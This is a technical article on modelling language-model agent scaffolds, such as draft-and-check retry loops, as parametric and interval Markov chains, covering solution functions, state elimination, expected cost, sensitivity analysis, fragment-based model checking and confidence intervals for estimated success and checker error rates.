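# Parametric and interval Markov chain models of language-model scaffolds with unknown success rates

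## An agent scaffold as a Markov chain with unknown rates

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The language model is a neural network that takes text and returns text. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness or a controller, is an ordinary computer program that calls the model, checks its output and decides whether to accept the answer, call the model again, run a tool or give up. A model that errs one time in four can still be useful if the scaffold catches most of the errors and tries again, but it is close to useless if the scaffold lets wrong answers through or never stops retrying.

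A Markov chain is a set of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. It suits scaffolds because the program defines the states and the possible moves between them, and the model's success rates determine the probabilities of those moves. Nobody knows those rates exactly, so the chains in this literature often use variables or ranges instead of fixed numbers.

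### What the program fixes

A scaffold's source code specifies its control flow, so a limit of three attempts, for example, can be read from the code without any measurement. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bases a theory of agent costs on separating this control flow from the model. Its controller has finitely many internal states and can access the content of the model's output only through memory addresses and short tags, such as "accept" or "reject", that a verifier returns. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same separation, between a finite control program and a random component, typically a language model, that picks among the actions the program permits.

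The success rate can't be read from source code and can only be estimated from observation. It depends on both the model and the kind of task. Zhao and colleagues put the error rate of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at 0.049 per step on chains of modular arithmetic, but that figure is little help in predicting how often the same model will make mistakes when writing a contract. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) likens each new model release to a hardware replacement. The rate may change with the next release, so the reliability of the program around the model can change even if its code stays the same.

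### The running example

A model drafts an answer, which is correct with probability *p*. A checker, which might be a test suite or another model call, accepts a correct draft with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. A good checker has *a* near 1 and *b* near 0. When the checker rejects a draft, the scaffold calls the model again. This loop is a Markov chain with five states:

- *Drafting*: the scaffold calls the model. The chain moves to *correct draft* with probability *p* and to *wrong draft* with probability 1 − *p*.
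- *Correct draft*: the checker runs. The chain moves to *accepted and correct* with probability *a* and back to *drafting* with probability 1 − *a*.
- *Wrong draft*: the checker runs. The chain moves to *accepted and wrong* with probability *b* and back to *drafting* with probability 1 − *b*.
- *Accepted and correct*: the run is over and the answer is right.
- *Accepted and wrong*: the run is over and the answer is wrong, though the checker passed it.

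The two endings are absorbing states, which a run never leaves. The other three states are transient. The scaffold cannot distinguish *correct draft* from *wrong draft*, which is why it needs the checker, and it cannot distinguish the two endings either. The modeller makes these distinctions, and assigning an actual run to one state or the other requires someone who knows the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues analyse the same loop in different notation, writing 1 − *p* as an error rate and using separate rates for the checker's false acceptances and false rejections. They also let the scaffold run several checks on each draft and require all of them to pass.

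The chain has two endings, although the program only ever observes one, because a chain with a single ending cannot distinguish stopping from succeeding. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models a pipeline in which a language model and a formal verifier work through four stages. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and failed attempts are retried. The only absorbing state is "Verified", which the pipeline reaches with probability 1 for any δ above zero, after 4/δ attempts on average. This result shows that the pipeline stops, but it carries over to correctness only to the extent that the verifier never passes a bad artefact and the specification captures what the user wanted. A single ending may be a fair simplification with a sound formal verifier, and the running example likewise loses its bad ending when *b* = 0, but it is not a fair one when the checker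 is a thin test suite or a second language model. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits chains to recorded agent runs, keeps separate absorbing states for success and failure.

Most real scaffolds also cap the number of attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses such a retry loop and distinguishes two failures, running out of budget and returning a wrong result as accepted. To add a cap to the running example, the modeller has to include the attempt number in the state. Runs whose last draft the checker rejects end in a third final state, *gave up*. With a cap of three attempts, the chain has twelve states, because each attempt has its own *drafting*, *correct draft* and *wrong draft* states and there are three final states.

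### Reachability and cost

The reachability probability of a set of states is the probability that a run eventually enters it. With the invented values *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, a single attempt yields an accepted correct draft with probability 0.63, an accepted wrong one with probability 0.06, and a rejection with probability 0.31. These probabilities are the same after each rejection, so runs end in correct and wrong acceptances in the ratio 63 to 6. The uncapped loop therefore reaches *accepted and correct* with probability 0.913 and *accepted and wrong* with probability 0.087.

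Those two probabilities add up to 1, so the loop has almost-sure termination, meaning that it stops with probability 1. A user who knows only this can't tell that about one in eleven accepted answers is wrong.

With a cap of three attempts, the probabilities become 0.886 for *accepted and correct*, 0.084 for *accepted and wrong* and 0.030 for *gave up*. The cap loses some correct answers and prevents very few wrong ones, because the checker is no stricter than before. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* similarly distinguishes the probability of success within a given number of steps from its limit as that number grows.

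Modellers can compute expected cost as well as reachability. They assign a cost to each state, and the expected cost is the average total that a run adds up before it ends. Zhao and colleagues found that a yes/no check by GPT-6 Astra used 0.874 times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) as a solving call. One attempt in the running example therefore costs as much as 1.874 solving calls. With the values above, the uncapped loop needs 1.45 attempts on average, so the expected cost of a run is about 2.7 solving calls, including runs that end in a wrong answer.

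Calculating over the whole run matters because figures for single steps can badly misrepresent the run. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment with tool-using agents in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they reached unsafe outcomes by other routes. This is a single study, and the survey grades such evidence low, but the per-action blocking rate was clearly the wrong measure in that experiment.

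### When the scaffold still has a choice

In the running example, the scaffold always retries after a rejection. Suppose instead that the designer is still deciding whether it should retry, call a more expensive model with a higher *p*, or stop. A Markov chain with a choice of actions in some states is a Markov decision process (MDP). For each state and each action available there, an MDP gives a probability distribution over next states. A policy determines which action to take. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how applying a policy to an MDP removes every choice and leaves an ordinary Markov chain.

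A finished scaffold with fixed rules is therefore a Markov chain. The MDP is for the design stage, when one can look for the policy with the best chance of reaching *accepted and correct* or the lowest expected cost. The choices in an MDP can also represent an attacker's possible actions, as in models of computer security (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*). The analyst would then look for the worst policy instead of the best.

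### Three ways to treat an unknown rate

The simplest treatment is to measure *p* and use the point estimate, here 0.7, in the chain. The result is the scaffold's performance if the rate is exactly 0.7. It does not reflect the amount of evidence behind the estimate, since seven successes in ten calls and seven thousand in ten thousand produce the same chain and the same 91.3%.

Alternatively, *p* can be left as an unknown parameter. A parametric Markov chain is one whose transition probabilities are expressions in unknown parameters. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) defines it by a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of parameters and a function that assigns a polynomial in those parameters to each pair of states. Assigning a value to every parameter gives an ordinary Markov chain, so one parametric chain represents an infinite family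 of them. The paper illustrates this with a procedure that simulates a six-sided die by flipping two coins. The order of the flips is specified but the coins' biases are the unknowns *x* and *y*, much as a scaffold specifies the order of its steps while the model's success rates are unknown.

Analyzing a parametric chain yields a solution function, which is a formula for a reachability probability or an expected cost in terms of the parameters. A designer can use it to find how the outcome depends on the rates and which rates are good enough. If *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2 in the uncapped loop, at least 95% of accepted answers are correct only when *p* is at least about 0.81. Because this threshold doesn't depend on a measurement of *p*, it stays valid when the vendor replaces the model, provided that *a* and *b* are the same for the new model's drafts. The designer then only has to compare the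 new model's *p* with the threshold.

The remaining option is to use an interval Markov chain, in which each transition probability lies between two bounds. If the data support no more than "*p* is between 0.6 and 0.8", the uncapped loop ends in *accepted and correct* with probability between 0.871 and 0.947. This suits someone who has to guarantee a success rate on the evidence at hand. They can promise at least 87.1% wherever in the range the true rate lies, but the promise depends on the range being correct.

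Parameters can also be given ranges. A region is a set of parameter values, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter, and one can check whether a guarantee holds throughout it. Jansen and colleagues point out that using parameters allows the same one to occur at several transitions. In the loop with three attempts, *p* governs three different *drafting* states. A parametric chain keeps it the same in all three. A plain interval chain has three separate ranges, so it also covers the case where the rate is 0.6 on the first attempt and 0.8 on the second. The range of the overall success probability is the same in both chains, since a lower rate at any attempt reduces it. However, the maximum probability of succeeding on exactly the second attempt is 0.205 with a shared *p* and 0.274 with separate rates, which can make the first draft likely to fail and the second likely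 to pass.

The outcome can change abruptly when a parameter reaches the edge of its range. Suppose *b* = 0, so the checker never passes a wrong draft. If *p* is above zero, however small, and the checker sometimes accepts a correct draft, the loop ends in *accepted and correct* with probability 1. If *p* = 0, the loop runs forever, because a transition has been removed. Parameter values that keep the probability of every possible transition above zero are called graph-preserving, and many results about parametric chains hold only for them.

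### What the model assumes

A chain of this kind has finitely many states, but a real agent's situation includes the whole conversation and perhaps a directory of files. The modeller therefore has to group a vast number of situations under a label such as *drafting*. Koohestani and colleagues define this grouping as an explicit function from concrete configurations to a finite set of abstract states. They also prove that the grouping is inexact for some architectures. An agent's possible traces form a regular language, which a finite-state machine can recognise, if its memory is bounded. If the agent can both read and write unbounded memory, the traces form a recursively enumerable language, and general questions about such systems can be undecidable. A finite chain can therefore only approximate a scaffold that keeps unlimited notes and branches on them.

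The other assumption is that a rate depends only on the current state. In the running example, the fifth draft is correct with the same probability *p* as the first, regardless of what the checker rejected in between. That looks doubtful. Later drafts may be more likely to be correct if the scaffold pastes the checker's complaint into the next prompt, and less likely if the question is so hard that the model repeats one wrong answer every time. The assumption also requires the checker's rate *b* to be the same for a glaring error and a subtle one, which looks doubtful too. Zhao and colleagues state these conditions in their theorem and report that a single pooled error rate did not fit their sampling data.

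A modeller can often make the assumption hold by adding information to the state. If the state includes the attempt number, *p* can split into *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The model then has three unknown rates instead of one, with fewer observations for each.

### Origins

Engineers modelled software this way decades before language models. Littlewood (1979), in *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure*, described a program whose control passes at random among failure-prone modules. Cheung (1980), in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, calculated a system's reliability from the reliability of each module and the measured probabilities of moving between modules, and added a sensitivity analysis to find the modules that matter most. Siegrist (1988), in *Reliability of systems with Markov transfer of control*, modelled runs that end either in failure or in a completed task,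 much like the separate endings above. The use of ranges for transition probabilities came from the theory of specification. Jonsson and Larsen (1991), in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, labelled transitions with sets of allowed probabilities, so that one description covers a whole set of processes. They wanted to check whether one specification contains another rather than express doubt about a measurement, but the mathematical object is nearly the same. The use of letters for unknown probabilities came from model checking, the automatic verification of a system model against a formal property. A symbolic method published in 2005, in the proceedings of a 2004 conference, writes the paths that lead to a target state as a regular expression and evaluates it piece by piece. The result is an exact fraction when the transitions carry rational numbers, and a ratio of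 two polynomials when some of them carry letters.

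## Success probability and cost as formulas in the unknown rates

The retry loop in the running example has three unknown rates: *p* for producing a correct draft, *a* for accepting a correct draft and *b* for accepting a wrong one. Leaving these rates as letters makes the loop a parametric Markov chain with the expressions *p*, 1 − *p*, *a*, 1 − *a*, *b* and 1 − *b* on its transitions. The solution function for success is a formula in these letters that gives the probability of ending in *accepted and correct*. *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification* (Jansen, Corzilius and colleagues, 2013) defines such a formula as a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another, that agrees with the ordinary Markov chain at every graph-preserving choice of values. In the running example, a choice is graph-preserving when all three rates are strictly between 0 and 1.

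### State elimination

State elimination finds the formula by removing the intermediate states one at a time and adjusting the remaining probabilities each time. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, 2018) gives a short algorithm for this. If the state being removed has a self-loop (a transition back to itself), the algorithm first deletes the loop and divides the state's other outgoing probabilities by 1 minus the loop's probability. Then, for each predecessor and successor of the state, it multiplies the probability of moving from the predecessor to the state by the probability of moving from the state to the successor, and adds the product to the probability of moving directly from the predecessor to the successor.

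The running example takes three steps:

1. Bypass *correct draft*. Its only predecessor is *drafting*, and its successors are *accepted and correct* and *drafting*. So *drafting* gains a direct transition to *accepted and correct* with probability *pa*, and a self-loop with probability *p*(1 − *a*).
2. Bypass *wrong draft*. Now *drafting* also has a transition to *accepted and wrong* with probability (1 − *p*)*b*, and its self-loop grows by (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).
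3. Remove the self-loop. Let *q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, the probability that an attempt ends in an acceptance of either kind. The self-loop has probability 1 − *q*, so the other two transitions have to be rescaled by dividing them by *q*.

The remaining chain moves in one step from *drafting* to either *accepted and correct*, with probability *pa*/*q*, or *accepted and wrong*, with probability (1 − *p*)*b*/*q*.

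The division in the last step comes from a geometric series, as Jansen and colleagues explain in the 2013 paper. A run can go round the loop zero or more times before it leaves, and the sum 1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … equals 1/*q*, which is also the expected number of attempts. This holds only if *q* is above zero, since otherwise the loop never stops.

If *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 (a weaker model with a stricter checker than in the earlier calculation), then *q* = 0.58. The loop ends in a correct acceptance with probability 0.931 and a wrong one with probability 0.069, after 1.72 attempts on average.

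State elimination works for costs too. When the algorithm removes a state, it adds that state's cost to each predecessor's, weighted by the probability of entering the state and the expected number of visits before leaving it, which is 1/(1 − the self-loop probability). The formula printed by Gainer and colleagues uses the expected number of self-loops, which is smaller by one and would leave out the first visit. If a drafting call costs 1 and a check costs *c*, each attempt costs 1 + *c* and the whole run costs (1 + *c*)/*q* on average. With *c* = 0.874, as measured by Zhao and colleagues, the average cost is 3.23 solving calls.

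### What another attempt buys

With a cap of *k* attempts, the geometric series stops after *k* terms. The probability of a correct acceptance within *k* attempts is then (*pa*/*q*)(1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ). For a wrong acceptance, (1 − *p*)*b* replaces *pa*. The values above give:

| Cap on attempts | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Gave up | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.040 | 0.420 | 1.00 |
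| 2 | 0.767 | 0.057 | 0.176 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.064 | 0.074 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.919 | 0.068 | 0.013 | 1.70 |
| none | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0 | 1.72 |

Raising the cap makes both correct and wrong acceptances more likely, because both formulas contain the factor 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The extra retries turn runs that would have given up into acceptances, with 13.5 correct for each wrong one. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability 0.931 whatever the cap. Even with unlimited retries, 6.9% of runs fail, and only a lower *b* or a higher *p* brings that figure close to zero.

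The formulas also imply that if the first attempt is worth making, the number of attempts should not be capped. Suppose a correct answer has some value, a wrong one does some harm and each attempt has a price. In this model, the expected net benefit of an attempt is the same for the tenth as for the first, so every later attempt is also worth making. A designer who sets the cap at three must therefore have a deadline or a fixed budget, or suspect that a task on which the model has failed three times is harder than average. The last reason may well be a good one, but it contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*.

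Dividing the expected cost of a run by its success probability gives the cost per correct answer, (1 + *c*)/(*pa*), or 3.47 solving calls, with or without a cap. It does not depend on *b*, so a team that tracked only cost per correct answer would see no change if the checker began to accept every wrong draft, even though about 43% of accepted answers would then be wrong.

### The same calculation with matrices

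Eliminating states by hand is practical for a chain of this size. For larger chains, it helps to write a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. *Parametric Markov Chains* (Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein, 2017) uses this form, with the reachability probabilities as the unique solution of a matrix equation whose coefficients are rational functions of the parameters.

Let *Q* be the matrix of transition probabilities among the transient states, and let *R* hold the probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. The matrix of the equations is then *I* − *Q*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Its inverse, *N* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹, is the fundamental matrix of the chain. It equals the sum *I* + *Q* + *Q*² + …, which is the geometric series again with a matrix in place of a number. An entry of *Q*ⁿ is the probability that a run starting in the row's state is in the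 column's state after *n* steps. Adding these up over all *n* gives the expected number of visits, so each entry of *N* counts how often a run that starts in the row's state visits the column's state before it ends. For the uncapped loop:

| Start | Visits to *drafting* | Visits to *correct draft* | Visits to *wrong draft* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *drafting* | 1/*q* = 1.72 | *p*/*q* = 1.03 | (1 − *p*)/*q* = 0.69 |
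| *correct draft* | (1 − *a*)/*q* = 0.17 | 1 + *p*(1 − *a*)/*q* = 1.10 | (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)/*q* = 0.07 |
| *wrong draft* | (1 − *b*)/*q* = 1.55 | *p*(1 − *b*)/*q* = 0.93 | 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)/*q* = 1.62 |

The diagonal entries of *N* count the start as a visit. Multiplying *N* by *R* gives the probability of each ending from each starting state, and multiplying *N* by a column of costs per visit gives the expected cost.

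The first row gives an average of 1.03 correct drafts per run, but only 93.1% of runs end with one because the checker rejects a tenth of correct drafts. After a wrong draft, a run needs 1.55 further drafting calls on average, as the third row shows.

### Which rate matters most

The derivative of a solution function with respect to a rate is the change in the outcome per unit change in that rate, with the other rates held fixed. For eventual success, the derivatives are *ab*/*q*² for *p*, *p*(1 − *p*)*b*/*q*² for *a* and −*p*(1 − *p*)*a*/*q*² for *b*. The table gives their values at *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, along with those for two other outcomes:

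| Outcome | With respect to *p* | With respect to *a* | With respect to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual success | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.64 |
| Success within three attempts | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.40 |
| Expected attempts, no cap | −2.38 | −1.78 | −1.19 |

Without a cap, the checker's false acceptance rate, *b*, matters most for eventual success. Lowering *b* by one percentage point raises eventual success by about 0.64 points, more than twice the gain from raising *p* by the same amount. With a cap of three, *p* matters most, because a weak model may now also run out of attempts. Improving *p* also reduces cost the most. Lowering *b* raises cost slightly, because some wrong drafts that would have ended the run now lead to another call. Which rate matters most therefore depends on the outcome and the cap.

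Derivatives are accurate only for small changes. At these values, the derivative predicts that raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 would add 0.080 to eventual success, but the formula gives 0.057. A change of one percentage point is also harder to achieve in some rates than in others. Lowering *b* from 0.10 to 0.09 means removing a tenth of all false acceptances, whereas raising *p* from 0.60 to 0.61 is a small improvement to a model.

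Writing the formula in terms of odds avoids both difficulties. The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds that a draft is correct multiplied by *a*/*b*. In this example, they are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5. Halving *b* or raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.75 would double these odds, so a designer can compare the two improvements directly on price.

A designer can also solve a solution function for a required rate. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two web services, the second of which runs only if the first is busy. The request succeeds with probability *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂. If the system must succeed 99% of the time and the first service is available at least 95% of the time, the second needs a rate of (0.99 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 0.8. The same arithmetic applies to a scaffold with a fallback model, provided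 that the scaffold detects every failure of the first model.

### How large the formulas become

State elimination is nearly the same procedure as Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, because removing a state means eliminating one unknown. Each step takes little computation when the entries are numbers. When they are polynomials, each step multiplies them together, and their degree can double every time in the worst case, according to the 2022 survey by Jansen and colleagues. Twenty such steps would raise the degree from 1 to 1,048,576. Much of this growth consists of factors shared by the numerator and denominator of a fraction. The model checkers PARAM and PRISM, which are programs that compute such formulas, cancel these factors by finding greatest common divisors. This is manageable for polynomials in one parameter but takes a lot of computation for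 polynomials in several.

Fraction-free Gaussian elimination avoids the search for common factors. At step *m*, it replaces each remaining entry *a*ᵢⱼ of the matrix by *a*ₘₘ*a*ᵢⱼ − *a*ᵢₘ*a*ₘⱼ, then divides by the diagonal entry from the previous step. This division is always exact, so every entry stays a polynomial. Hutschenreiter and colleagues point out that the degrees then grow only linearly. When the transition probabilities are linear expressions such as *p* and 1 − *p*, the polynomials in the solution have degree at most the number of states. The technique probably goes back to Camille Jordan, but they knew of no earlier study of it for parametric Markov chains. It seems to help most when the chain is dense, with many transitions per state. Ordinary state elimination was faster on most of the benchmarks in the survey.

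The order of elimination also matters a lot. In the running example, removing the two draft states first gives *q* directly. Gaussian elimination that begins with *drafting* also gives *q*, but it creates the product *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) twice, with opposite signs, and has to cancel it. Removing a state with ten predecessors and ten successors can create up to a hundred new transitions, so it is usually a bad idea to remove a state early if every path passes through it. Finding the best order is NP-hard even for the simpler problem of converting an acyclic finite automaton into a regular expression. The tools therefore use rules of thumb, such as counting the transitions into each state, and the best rule varies from chain to chain.

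Computing a solution function still takes time exponential in the number of parameters and polynomial in the number of states. The survey illustrates the exponential growth with a chain of *n* steps, each with its own failure rate *x*ᵢ. The probability of getting through all of them is (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*ₙ), and multiplying out the brackets gives 2ⁿ terms, which is over a billion for a pipeline of 30 steps.

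The polynomial part follows from the bound on the degree. In a chain with twelve states and linear transition probabilities, such as the running example with a cap of three, no polynomial in the solution has a degree above 12. The number of possible terms up to that degree is 455 with three parameters and about 11 billion with 30. Most formulas have far fewer terms than these upper limits, but the growth is a reason to use few separate rates. The formula stays smaller when all attempts share one rate *p* than when each has its own.

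By 2022, it had become feasible to compute solution functions for models that once seemed far too large. For a model of a fault-prone circuit with about 300,000 states and 400,000 transitions, the survey reports a function with 4,640 terms and degrees up to 200, computed in about 90 seconds. For a network of 76 random variables with 200 parameters, the function had about 7.5 million terms and took about 400 seconds. The number of states is evidently a poor guide to the size of the function, since even a small model can produce a large one. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, calls the function for a 90-state model of a simplified children's board game "already very large". It adds that such functions generally explode in size, and points to analyses in Storm that never compute them.

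Part of the problem is how a program writes the formula down. The product above has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out but only *n* factors when left factored. Gainer and colleagues stored their functions as arithmetic circuits, in which each addition, multiplication or inversion is a node that other nodes can reuse. Combining two functions then means adding one node, without cancelling common factors. On their case studies, this was 20 to 120 times faster than storing each function as a reduced fraction. The circuits can grow to millions of nodes, too many for a person to read, but a computer can still evaluate them quickly for any given rates, in time proportional to the number of nodes. This is fast enough to plot a curve or recheck a requirement while the system is running.

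### Solving by fragments

Solving by fragments takes the same idea further and never assembles a single formula. A fragment is a group of transient states with one entry, and with exits from which the run cannot move on to another state inside the group, except in later versions back to the entry. Calinescu, Paterson and Johnson (2018), in *Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge*, proved that one can replace a fragment by a single state without changing the reachability probabilities or the expected total cost, so long as the target states lie outside it. The procedure has four steps:

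1. Compute formulas for the probability of leaving the fragment by each exit and for the cost incurred inside it.
2. Build a smaller chain in which one state with those probabilities and that cost stands in for the whole fragment.
3. Solve the smaller chain.
4. Keep the formulas from the first and third steps together as a set.

With a cap of three, each attempt in the running example is a fragment made up of its *drafting*, *correct draft* and *wrong draft* states. Replacing each fragment with a single state reduces the chain from twelve states to six. The success probability is *s*(1 + *r* + *r*²), where *s* = *pa* and *r* = 1 − *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*. Expanded in *p*, *a* and *b*, it is a polynomial with ten terms. The saving is trivial here, but in a long workflow each further step multiplies the number of expanded terms without doing the same to the short definitions.

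Calinescu and colleagues relied on experts to identify fragments that recur in a given kind of software, and stored the formulas for each in a library. In one of these patterns, which resembles many scaffolds, the system tries a first service, then a second if the first fails, and if both fail it starts again with probability *r*. It succeeds with probability (*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂)/(1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)*r*), and its expected cost is (*c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*c*₂) over the same denominator. For example, if a model with a success rate of 0.6 and a cost of 1 is backed by one with a rate of 0.8 and a cost of 5, and the system restarts half the time when both fail, the success probability is 0.958 and the expected cost is 3.13. Like the fallback formula above, these formulas assume that the system detects every failure, so they don't account for wrong answers that pass a checker.

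The 2021 paper by Fang and colleagues introduced an algorithm that divides a chain into fragments automatically, removing the need for experts. The benefit depended heavily on the number of parameters. On a vending-machine controller with 104 states, Storm took 0.04 seconds when 10% of the possible parameters were unknown and 911 seconds when 50% were. At 60% and above, it did not finish within the one-hour limit. The fragment method took between 13 and 18 seconds throughout.

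*Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) extended the algorithm to costs and tested it on more models. Its main example, roughly the closest in this literature to an agent scaffold, is a currency-trading workflow with six operations, each backed by two services with retries. The chain has only 29 states but 29 unknown probabilities, and neither Storm nor PRISM could produce a formula within 60 minutes. The fragment method took 5 to 8 seconds, depending on the property. Across 21 variants of the workflow and four properties, it completed all 84 analyses, while Storm completed 31 and PRISM 15. In one extreme case, its set of formulas needed 2,629 arithmetic operations, compared with 593,426 for Storm's single formula.

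The developers ran these tests of their own method on a laptop, against versions of Storm and PRISM that are now several years old, so the times may not reflect current performance. Storm was faster on most models with up to 20 parameters, because dividing the chain into fragments takes more time than it saves on an easy problem. Using fragments was faster on almost all models with more than 30. The developers therefore made their tool send small problems straight to Storm, and they suggest setting the cutoff between 21 and 30 parameters. A scaffold with one model, one checker and three rates is far below that range, while a workflow with a dozen specialised agents, each with its own success, acceptance and retry rates, would be above it.

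The algorithm cannot split a group of states in which every state has transitions to every other, because the group has no interior states to hide. Fragments also lose the length of a path, since many steps collapse into one state, so the method cannot compute the probability that a run succeeds within, say, ten steps. This limitation is mild for scaffolds, because once the attempt number is part of the state, the probability of success within *k* attempts is an ordinary reachability probability, which the fragments preserve.

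## Turning observed calls into confidence intervals

At *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the uncapped loop succeeds with probability 0.931. In practice, rates like these come from a limited experiment. If an expert finds 60 of 100 drafts from the model correct, the true *p* could easily be 0.55 or 0.65, which would change the loop's success probability to 0.917 or 0.944. A confidence interval replaces the single estimate with a range of rates that allows for this sampling error.

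### What a confidence interval promises

If the team repeated its experiment many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate *p*, whatever *p* is. The one interval the team has either contains *p* or doesn't, so 95% is not the probability that *p* lies in it. The interval also isn't a range for how many of the next 100 drafts will be correct, since that number varies by chance even when *p* is known exactly. The 95% guarantee requires that the drafts be independent and all have the same probability of being correct, and pooling samples from different kinds of tasks can violate both conditions.

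A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true rate. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated level for every possible rate. Many popular methods reach it only on average over all rates. One is the Wald interval, whose textbook formula for a 95% level is *f* ± 1.96√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*), where *f* is the observed fraction of successes among *n* observations. With 50 observations and a stated level of 90%, its coverage fell short for many rates. When there are no successes, the interval has zero width, even after only three observations.

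### The Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For *k* successes in *n* observations and an allowed error probability δ, it gives the interval

*k*/*n* ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)),

cut off at 0 and 1. With *n* = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136. Because the margin doesn't depend on *k*, one can work out the sample size in advance. A margin of ε takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations, which is 738 for a margin of 0.05 at the 95% level.

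The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its lower end is the rate at which *k* or more successes would have probability δ/2, and its upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer would. In closed form, it runs from *B*(δ/2; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1) to *B*(1 − δ/2; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*), where *B*(*u*; α, β) is the *u*-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters α and β. Standard statistical software computes these quantiles. At the 95% level, the two methods compare as follows:

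| Data | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 60 successes in 100 | 0.464 to 0.736 | 0.497 to 0.697 |
| 54 in 60 | 0.725 to 1 | 0.795 to 0.962 |
| 4 in 40 | 0 to 0.315 | 0.028 to 0.237 |
| 0 in 40 | 0 to 0.215 | 0 to 0.088 |

Clopper-Pearson improves most on Hoeffding's interval when the observed fraction is near 0 or 1. It is widest when half the observations are successes, but even then it needs only about 400 observations for a margin of 0.05. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared worst-case sample sizes over a range of precisions and found that Hoeffding's interval always needed more observations. They also recommended the Wilson score interval with continuity correction as equally sound. Budde and colleagues disagree because the Wilson interval's coverage dips slightly below the stated level at high confidence for rates near 0 or 1. A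 good checker's error rate lies in that range, so Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice here.

When there are no successes, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/*n*). If the checker accepted none of 40 wrong drafts, the point estimate *b* = 0 would imply that the loop always succeeds. But the upper end for *b* is 0.088, so with *p* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.9 the guaranteed success probability is only 0.939. When there are no failures, the upper end is 1 and the lower end is (δ/2)^(1/*n*).

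If none of 20 drafts is correct, the interval for *p* runs from 0 to 0.168. At *p* = 0, a loop with a perfect checker never stops. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that no finite run of failures can distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one. The modeller therefore has to assume that *p* is above zero, or cap the attempts.

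### Testing a requirement

Suppose the loop must succeed at least 90% of the time and the team knows that *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1. The point estimate of the loop's success probability is 0.931, which meets the requirement. But at the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for *p*, that probability is 0.899, so the team narrowly fails to show that the requirement holds.

With these checker rates, the requirement amounts to *p* ≥ 0.5. A model with *p* = 0.5 would produce 60 or more correct drafts in 100 with probability 0.028, just above the 0.025 that a 95% interval allows at each end. The loop would have passed with the Wald interval, which starts at 0.504. It would also have passed with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which puts the whole 5% at the lower end. The one-sided bound is legitimate when an upper limit on *p* isn't needed, but the team must choose it before seeing the data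 so that it can't pick whichever version passes.

### Three unknown rates

Usually *a* and *b* are unknown too. Suppose the team runs the checker on all 100 drafts, and it accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones and 4 of the 40 wrong ones. The estimates are again 0.9 and 0.1.

This calculation needs the expert's labels. The scaffold's logs record only that the checker accepted 58 of 100 drafts, which gives an estimate of 0.58 for *q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Many combinations of *p*, *a* and *b* give the same *q*. With *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.26, for example, *q* is also 0.58, but the loop succeeds only 78% of the time. The expert must label rejected drafts as well as accepted ones, because estimating *a* requires counting the correct drafts that the checker rejected. The labels must also come from a more reliable source than the checker, or its false acceptances will be counted as successes.

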